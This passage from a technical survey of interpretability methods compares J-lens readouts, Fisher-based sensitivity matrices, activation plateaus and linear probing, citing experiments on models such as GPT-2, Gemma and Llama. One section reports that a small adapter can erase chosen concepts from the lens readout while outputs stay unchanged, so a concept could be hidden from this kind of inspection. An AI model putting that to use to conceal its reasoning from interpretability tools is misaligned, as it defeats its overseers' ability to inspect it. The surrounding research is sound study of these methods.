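This test measures how well a readout predicts the next token, which the J-lens is not designed to do. A readout that lists "spider" just before the model outputs "8" fails this test, even if it passes the test for intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 result agrees with a similar comparison that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens also came last, behind even the logit lens at most layers.

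The GPT-2 replication also measured how well each lens predicted the actual tokens one to five positions ahead, which is closer to the purpose of the J-lens. The logit lens did better again, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small. A gap of 8 nats means it gave the correct tokens about 3,000 times as much probability. But this test still penalises a readout for listing a concept that the text never names. Neither test involved finding known intermediate steps or swapping them, so the replication provides little evidence about the main claim. It does show that the J-lens predicts text poorly in small models.

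### Responses to activations that never occur

A Jacobian includes the response to changes in every direction, even directions in which real activations never move. Suppose real activations (a, b) always lie evenly spread around the circle a² + b² = 1, and compare two models:

M₁ = a

M₂ = a × (3 − 2(a² + b²))

On the circle, the bracket equals 1, so the two models give the same output for every activation that actually occurs. But the average slope with respect to a is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, while the average slope with respect to b is zero in both. For the activation (1, 0), the first model's lens gives a score of 1 and the second's gives −1. The difference comes entirely from how the models would respond to activations off the circle.

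Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to track your tangent space* that, under mild technical conditions, a language model's J-lens can change in this way while its outputs stay the same. They also trained a small adapter that erased chosen concepts from the readout without changing the model's output. If a developer had a reason to hide a concept from the lens, or if training favored hiding it, the concept's absence from the readout would be weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

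To remedy this, Mackey and colleagues tried keeping only the response to directions in which real activations move, but the readouts became substantially worse because the remaining effects largely cancelled in the middle and late layers. The ordinary J-lens therefore works partly because of how the model responds to activations it doesn't normally produce. Ordinary training may make these responses informative, but it isn't guaranteed to.

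### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can only identify concepts that fit in one token. In a test where the model considers blackmail, the readout lists "black", and a person has to guess the rest. The available words also depend on the vocabulary's language. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the invited review found these in readouts for ambiguous sentences and puns. An English vocabulary has no single token for such a phrase, so a lens that uses one could miss the same concept.

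Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages, subtract the average for other words, and correct for correlations between entries of the activation.

On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate word grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, the template lens learns from contexts where a word usually comes next, which makes it similar to a regression. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate word.

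### Early layers, the R-lens and the J++ lens

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, notes that J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

 

The J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token. The survey also lists this limited range among the method's open problems. For this reason, *U-Space* (2026), which uses an averaged Jacobian to study uncertainty in language models, takes its readings two-thirds of the way through each model.

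Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read what is there. The R-lens, which *U-Space* credits to Blank and colleagues, gives evidence for the second explanation. It uses the same average but applies RelP's rules for normalisation and MLP layers in the backward pass. The rules' advantage on large changes may suit them to a lens, because a lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation.

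In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens listed it in layer 14. The R-lens did not improve on the J-lens in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

An early "Japan" could reflect a fixed association with the word "sushi", so the R-lens developers also removed the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, this reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens directions did. The same was true when they changed only the first half of the layers, with a few exceptions among smaller models. At least some of the noise in early J-lens readouts therefore comes from the method.

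The J-lens weights every starting position equally, which is another source of noise. If four positions have a slope of 1 and a fifth has a slope of −24, the average is −4, which has the wrong sign for most of them. In GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank of the next token in early layers from about 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still did better. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference, so the problem seems to vary between models.

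Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address it with the J++ lens. They group similar activations at each layer, compute an average Jacobian for each group, and combine these averages using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out words that appear without good reason. It is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly.

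Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as a preliminary result, that the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other two lenses in their tests. The J++ lens also depends on the examples and objective used to train its weights, whereas the original J-lens needs no training.

### Reading neurons

The lens can translate any direction in the residual stream, including the fixed vector w that a neuron writes. Multiplying w by J_ℓ and applying the unembedding gives the words that the neuron promotes on average, without running a prompt.

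In the earlier two-number example, a neuron that writes (0, 1) has a score of 2 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Apart from the final normalisation, these scores are the average slopes of the two logits with respect to the neuron's activation. If the activation is negative, the neuron suppresses both words. The logit lens would give this neuron a score of 0 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", which leaves out its effect on "spider" through later layers.

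Many neurons may have no clear label of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the next MLP layer responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Its response to the vectors that neurons write was about the same as its response to random directions. A neuron whose effect reverses between contexts would also have an average effect near zero. The lens is therefore more useful for suggesting what a neuron does, once attribution patching has found it, than for deciding which neurons matter on a particular prompt.

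## Sensitive directions in a single context, and how far a small-step result extends

The J-lens averages Jacobians over many texts, so it can miss a direction that strongly affects the output on one prompt. To find these directions, a researcher can use the Jacobian for that prompt alone and weight the logits by the model's probabilities. Shafran and Geva do this with a matrix called G, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues also derive in *FishBack* (2026). G describes the effects of very small steps, but most interventions take large ones, so its predictions need testing at those larger sizes.

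### Deriving the sensitivity matrix

With J as the Jacobian from an activation to the logits, a small step of size α along a direction v of length 1 shifts the logits by about αJv. The slopes of the KL divergence, Q(k) − P(k), are all zero before the step, so the leading term comes from the second derivatives. Differentiating Q(k) − P(k) once more gives the softmax Jacobian, which at the starting point is

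F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p lists the model's probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is also the Fisher information of the output distribution, a standard measure of how quickly a distribution changes with its parameters, in this case the logits. Inserting the logit shift gives

D ≈ ½(αJv)ᵀF(αJv) = ½α²vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

The network's own second derivatives drop out because the formula multiplies them by Q(k) − P(k), which is zero at the start.

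To see what vᵀGv measures, let s = Jv be the logit shifts for a step of length 1. Then

vᵀGv = Σ p(k)(s(k) − s̄)²

where s̄ is the probability-weighted average shift. This is the variance of the shifts, and its square root is the sensitivity along v. A step that raises every logit by 5 has zero variance, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A step that moves only very unlikely tokens also scores close to zero.

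In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, moving the second logit by 1 gives a variance of 0.09 and a predicted divergence of 0.045. The true divergence is 0.059 for raising the logit and 0.035 for lowering it. The formula gives the same value for a step and its opposite, so it cannot capture this difference.

Suppose an activation has two entries and G = diag(9, 0.01). The sensitivity is √9 = 3 along the first axis and √0.01 = 0.1 along the second, a 30-fold difference. For a step of 0.1, the predicted divergences are 0.045 and 0.00005, which differ 900-fold. Reaching 0.045 along the second axis would take a step of 3, and the small-step formula may not hold at that distance.

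In a real model, the most and least sensitive directions rarely line up with single entries of the activation. They are the eigenvectors of G with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the squared sensitivity along its eigenvector.

G is as large as the Hessian, and J is even larger, so Shafran and Geva avoid building either matrix. They compute Jv with a forward derivative calculation, multiply the result by F, and run a backward pass to get Gv. Repeatedly multiplying random vectors by G then reveals the most sensitive directions. In the two-entry example, one multiplication turns (1, 1) into (9, 0.01), which points almost exactly along the first axis.

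### How few directions carry the sensitivity

Shafran and Geva studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B at five depths. They call the sensitivity along a direction its capacity. They tested it by moving activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128 and comparing the predicted KL divergence with the observed one. The two agreed closely at 60% of the model's depth, and the errors were similar at other depths and for output positions up to 16 tokens later.

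This supports the formula's dependence on step size more than its ranking of directions. Increasing the strength from 0.3 to 128 multiplies the predicted divergence by about 180,000, so predictions can follow the overall trend even if many are wrong by a factor of two. Random directions are also about equally sensitive, because with the spread of eigenvalues in these models, vᵀGv for a random direction would typically differ from the average by only 20–30%.

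To count the directions that carry most of the sensitivity, Shafran and Geva use the participation ratio:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. Five equal eigenvalues and no others give a ratio of 5, while diag(9, 0.01) gives 1.002. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in later ones.

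The remaining directions can still matter when the ratio is low. For example, one eigenvalue of 100 and a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1 give a ratio of about 4, although the thousand small ones make up half the sum.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues computed G exactly in GPT-2 small and found a similar pattern. Their figures imply a participation ratio of about 6 in layer 3 and 30 or more in layers 9 and 11, out of 768 dimensions. They also show how sensitivity can become concentrated in early layers. If A is the Jacobian of one layer and G is the matrix after that layer, the matrix before it is AᵀGA. If each layer doubles a change in one direction and leaves a change in another direction the same, the ratio between the two eigenvalues grows fourfold per layer, or by a factor of about a million over ten layers. Real layers can undo one another's stretching, so the concentration may grow more slowly.

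### Responsiveness and alignment

Capacity measures how much the output changes, but not which words become more likely. To include this, Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a set of tokens and approximate the change in their total probability, P, as

change in P ≈ α × capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). It peaks at 0.5 when P = 0.5 and is about 0.1 when P = 0.01, because the same logit shift adds less probability to an unlikely token. Alignment is the probability-weighted correlation between the logit shifts and membership in the token set. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the step suppresses the concept.

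For a step of 0.1 with a capacity of 3, a responsiveness of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.5, the predicted change is 0.1 × 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015. This would raise P from 1% to about 2.5%.

The most sensitive position is therefore not always the best place to intervene. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had the highest capacity, but a direction for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. The predicted effect on the answer "green" was 3.2 times as large at the earlier position.

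Shafran and Geva then measured real interventions for 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they added the difference between the average activations in texts with and without that concept. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it.

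The token sets are only a rough measure of a concept. Each set includes every token that appeared in sentences written to express the concept but not in a few hundred neutral sentences, so it can contain incidental words.

Alignment also depends heavily on context. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote a concept most efficiently in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles, and a direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the context's own best direction. In later layers, it had at most 40%. A direction that works well on one prompt may therefore have little effect on another.

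### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

A sensitivity matrix computed at one point describes the response around that point, but experiments have suggested that this response often changes abruptly further away. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random ones while keeping their length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about 68% of its own length. They call this flat region an activation plateau. Randomly generated starting activations did not show the same pattern.

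The comparison with random starting points matters because KL divergence starts flat even without a plateau. If the divergence rises with the square of the step size, moving a quarter of the distance produces only a sixteenth of the final value. Distances between later activations are easier to interpret because they grow in proportion to the step when the response is linear.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the model was more sensitive in directions towards other real activations than in random directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, which Heimersheim now thinks may explain much of that difference. The correction doesn't affect the plateau result.

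In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) instead moved an activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They changed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word, the distance was flat at first, jumped, and flattened again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it grew almost linearly.

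Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, within which the model gives similar predictions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper with training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. The models had at most 7 billion parameters.

### Tests in newer models

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flat regions to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also became flatter, and the boundaries sharper, as more layers processed the changed activation. The size of the MLP Jacobians rose sharply at the boundaries. These results come from a few example prompts, so they are better evidence of how plateaus can form than of how common they are.

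A toy model shows how the effect can build up over layers. Suppose each layer applies

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

where x = 0 represents one prompt and x = 1 another. The function leaves both endpoints in place but pulls nearby points towards them. Starting at 0.3, three layers give 0.216, 0.120 and 0.040. At the midpoint, each layer has a slope of 1.5, so the slope over three layers is 1.5³, or about 3.4. Each layer is fairly smooth, but together they produce two flat regions with a steep boundary between them.

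Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how far they had to rotate an early activation along each of two directions, and along mixtures of the two, to produce a response of a fixed size. They then fitted

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₂)^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of movement in the two directions, and x₁ and y₂ are the amounts needed in each direction alone. A response that depends on a quadratic form, such as vᵀGv, gives p = 2.

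In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.02 for random directions and 2.30 for directions between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The difference is consistent but modest, since at p = 2.30 an equal mixture has to move only about 5% further than it would at p = 2. A quadratic form therefore describes the relative sensitivity of these directions fairly well even for large steps. That form may differ from the G computed at the starting activation, because the fit uses the amounts needed at the larger distance.

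In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle that passed through two activations from real text, and found a highly sensitive barrier between them. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance usually had no such barrier. Barrier height distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUC of at least 0.94 in every model. Some of these experiments removed the preceding text, so the barriers may differ in ordinary prompts.

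The boundaries can also correspond to changes in behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers fell into separate low-sensitivity regions along a refusal direction. Moving an activation at just one token position into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

The cause of the plateaus is uncertain. They may correct small errors that arise when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness learned in training. In either case, a small-step measurement can miss what happens at a plateau's boundary.

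### Small and large slopes

In the three-layer toy model, the slope at x = 0 is zero, so the gradient estimate for moving to x = 1 is no change, but the output actually changes by 1. The zero slope shows that small changes from this starting point have little effect on the output, not that the direction is unimportant. This is a form of saturation, except that the output can start responding again after a long flat stretch. Similarly, a direction with a near-zero eigenvalue in G may lead to a boundary that G does not capture.

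At x = 0.5, the slope is about 3.4, so the gradient predicts an increase of about 1.7 for a step of 0.5. The actual increase is 0.5, because the response flattens after the boundary. The large gradient correctly shows that small changes matter there, but it overestimates the effect of crossing into the next region.

The close agreement that Shafran and Geva found can coexist with plateaus, because their random directions do not necessarily lead towards an activation from another prompt. They also measure perturbation strength as an absolute size, so the same strength can be small relative to one model's residual stream and large relative to another's. The agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that G will predict the effect of a swap between two particular prompts.

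*FishBack* gives some evidence that G remains useful for larger changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used G to choose steps that changed a verb's form while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Following the verb-form gradient without G caused a median of 1.3 times as much disturbance in GPT-2 small, and 1.8 to 2.5 times as much in the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. The difference was not significant in the deepest layers tested in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, the method recomputed G after every step, so this result supports using G for a series of small steps more than for a single large one.

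### Sweeping the step size

A direct check is to try several step sizes and compare the predicted and measured changes. For a patch shift δ, a researcher can:

1. Run the base prompt, record M, and use one backward pass to compute ∇M·δ.
2. Choose fractions t of the patch shift, such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on up to 1, with extra points between 0.1 and 1.
3. Run the model with the activation set to a + tδ for each fraction, and record the change in M.
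4. Plot the measured change against the predicted change, t∇M·δ.

At t = 1, the measurement is ordinary activation patching. Points on the diagonal mean the prediction is accurate at that size. For KL divergence, the prediction is ½t²δᵀGδ, so a plot of the divergence against t on logarithmic axes should have a slope of 2 while the formula holds.

The table shows a sweep for a made-up response that is nearly flat at first and has a steep boundary at t = 1:

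M(t) = 1/(1 + e^(10 − 10t))

| Step t | Predicted change | Measured change | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000048 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.000078 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.00023 | 0.0066 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.00045 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The gradient estimate is accurate to within 5% at t = 0.01, but at the full patch it is too small by a factor of 1,100. The sweep therefore has to reach the size of the intervention the researcher cares about, with enough points to locate any jump.

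Very small steps can also give misleading results, because rounding can hide the response. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the size of a disturbance in later layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. But below a certain initial size, the later disturbance stopped shrinking because the model used 16-bit numbers, which are spaced about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. If results from the smallest steps don't match the gradient, repeating them in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding is responsible.

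*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) includes a similar sweep for changes to a model's weights. On 100 factual prompts in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gradient predicted the change in the target logit well for steps up to 0.01 but failed at 0.1. These limits do not apply to activations, which have different scales and affect the output differently.

Including negative steps also helps separate the slope from the curvature. In the toy response M = 3a − a² at a = 0, a step of 1 raises M by 2, while a step of −1 lowers it by 4. Half the difference between the two changes is 3, which matches the slope, and their average is −1, which is the curvature term. Repeating the sweep on several prompts shows whether a jump occurs at a similar distance each time. Averaging over prompts could blur the jumps into a gradual rise.

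## Sensitivity compared with probing

A step-size sweep shows how far a gradient's prediction holds along a direction, but not what information the model's activations carry along it. A probe measures that information by learning to predict a property from the activations. Gradients and probes often identify different directions, and recent studies compare how well these directions detect a concept and change the output.

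### What each method needs and shows

| | Probe | Gradient on one prompt | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Prompts labelled for the property | A metric and access to the model's internals | Unlabelled text |
| Computation | One forward pass per prompt, then a small classifier for each layer | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Up to millions of backward passes, once per model |
| A high score shows | The property is decodable at that point | A small change there would change the metric on that prompt | A small change there would, on average, make a word more likely |

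A trained linear probe needs only a dot product for each new activation, so it can monitor a model as it runs. A gradient needs no labels, but it takes a new backward pass for every prompt and metric. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rate both methods as medium in resource use. They rate gradients as moderate evidence for causal claims and probes as weak evidence.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. In the earlier example, where b was 1 on French prompts and 0 on all others, a probe could identify French prompts perfectly from b, even though changing b had no effect on M.

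A gradient can be large along a direction in which the model's activations never vary. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and M = a + 10b, but b is 0 on every real input. The gradient is (1, 10), which points almost entirely along b, and adding 1 to b would raise M by 10. But b never varies, so it can't explain why the model responds differently to different inputs. A probe trained on real activations would get no information from b. Attribution patching also avoids the problem, since the patch shift between two real prompts is zero in b. Gradient norms and the J-lens don't avoid it. Mackey and colleagues were able to change the J-lens's readouts while the model's outputs stayed the same.

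Low scores are ambiguous too. A linear probe may do no better than chance on a property that is present whenever a and b have the same sign, although a nonlinear probe could decode it perfectly. A component that influences the output can still have a zero gradient if the response is saturated.

### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy can come from what the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

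Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random tags almost as well. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

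Later papers criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations. This total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises its answers gets a worse score.

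*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses prompts to extract the property, reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the word, and a lookup table can map each word to its random tag. This undermines the assumption behind control tasks that activations hold no information about the random tags, so any success must come from the probe.

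Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

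These controls test whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations, but not whether the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined this by training models on tasks that did or did not require a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses the information that a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, projected out the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the remaining activations and measured how well it could still predict words.

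The table shows four of the six properties they studied. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
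| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect where phrases began, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much.

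Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. Six points are too few to rule out a strong relationship, so the phrase result is better evidence than the correlation.

That result also depends on the set-up. Accuracy was so high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when predicting a hidden word. The test also measures only effects after the point of removal, so earlier layers may already have used the information.

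The main criticism of amnesic probing is that it removes too much information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe puts some weight on features other than the concept's, even in a set-up designed to favour the concept's features. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two methods that are more targeted. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between class averages. LEACE provably removes all linearly decodable information about the concept.

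Changing a concept to another value may be a better test than removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared methods on how fully they changed the target concept and how little they changed anything else. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, but interventions that changed a concept's value were more reliable than those that removed the concept.

### Why good detectors can be poor controls

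Even when a model uses a property, the best probe for it may point in a direction that barely affects the output. Suppose a property z is 0 or 1, and both entries of an activation track it with random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in a and 0.2 in b, and the metric is M = a. The model therefore uses the noisy copy and ignores the clean one. If both values of z are equally common and the noise is Gaussian and independent, three natural choices of direction give these results:

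| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Accuracy at detecting z | Change in M for a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe, about (0.04, 1) | 99.5% | 0.04 |
| Difference between class averages, (0.71, 0.71) | 84% | 0.71 |
| Gradient, (1, 0) | 69% | 1 |

The probe relies on b because b has less noise. This makes the probe the best of the three methods for detection and the worst for control. The difference between averages does not account for noise, so it ranks second on both measures.

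Studies of real models have found similar gaps. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared probes that detect which values a text emphasises to directions that change this emphasis. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.025 to 0.037 across the layers tested, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). Random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so the two kinds of direction were almost unrelated.

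In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated the two kinds of question. But adding the difference between their average activations made the model refuse less and invent more answers. A direction built from the output weights of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

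Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between two directions doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the information. Two directions that each separated real from invented things almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11. For another behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a single direction both detected the formatting and removed it on every query, yet a direction built from activations for the same behaviour was nearly at right angles to that one. A low cosine may therefore mean only that many different directions can detect the same thing.

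Sensitivity can help train probes that are better at steering a model. Shafran and Geva averaged their sensitivity matrix G over texts with and without a concept, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained a probe restricted to them. To compare it with an ordinary probe, they added each probe's direction while the model wrote up to 50 tokens, then scored the text for both fluency and expression of the concept. The restricted probes improved the median score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

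So directions that affect the output also contain most of the information an ordinary probe needs for detection. But the restricted probes often did only about as well as the difference between average activations, which takes far less work to compute.

### Splitting probes for unspoken steps

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests more directly which part of a probe matters. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken intermediate step in two-step questions. To build the probe for China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediate steps. The probe is therefore a difference between averages, not a trained classifier.

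They approximated each probe with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors. This J-lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, or roughly a third of its length. They then used the J-lens part and the remainder separately to swap one concept for another, such as China for France, on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
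| The J-lens part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The small J-lens part was therefore as effective as the word vectors and more than twice as effective as the remainder. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder worked mostly by making later layers write the new concept into J-lens directions. But part of the drop may occur because holding the J-lens part fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength in later layers, where it may outweigh the swap. Swapping the remainder rarely changes the answer when the J-lens part is held fixed, but the model may still need the remainder.

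A related experiment rules out size as the explanation for a similar gap. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector in the same way and scaled all the changes to the same size. Swapping the J-lens part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, put the new word among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

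The answers in these tests depend on a concept the model could name, which is what the J-lens is built to find. The same paper describes tasks where the lens is a poor guide to what the model uses.

### Language and character counts

One experiment used eight short passages whose language was clear from the text but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the J-lens vectors for two languages at the question's tokens.

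| Task, for a Spanish passage | Original answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the language appeared in J-lens readouts about equally often in every task. The swap changed the answer in essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but it had little effect on the other two tasks. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still have recognised Spanish from the passage. The result shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the J-lens representation at those tokens, though it may depend on it elsewhere.

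The other experiment involved the number of characters in a line. The model read passages with line breaks at a roughly constant width, then either continued the text, stated the length of a line, or gave the first letter of that number. For one passage, it answered "46" when asked for the length and "F", for "forty-six", when asked for the first letter. After the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties, the answers became "65" and "S".

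When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. The swap did not move the break. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost absent from the readout when the model continued the text, more common when it reported the count, and most common when it had to turn the count into a letter.

The model placed the break correctly while the lens showed no count. It needs some information about line length to do this, so the lens must have missed that information. The model may store the count in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words, and a probe trained on line lengths might find it there. The failed swap adds little to this evidence, because there was almost nothing in the lens to swap.

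Average sensitivity can therefore flag information that the current task doesn't use and miss information that it does use. Not all gradients have the second problem. The gradient of the line-break token's logit on this passage measures effects on the decision itself, so it could detect the count even if no number is ever likely to appear.

Routine tasks may often depend on information that the J-lens doesn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, excluding those for words the model was about to output. Even the strongest version of this removal barely affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification, but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. A researcher studying sentiment classification would therefore have more reason to use a probe or a gradient for that output than to use the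 J-lens.

### Gradients and activations on the same tasks

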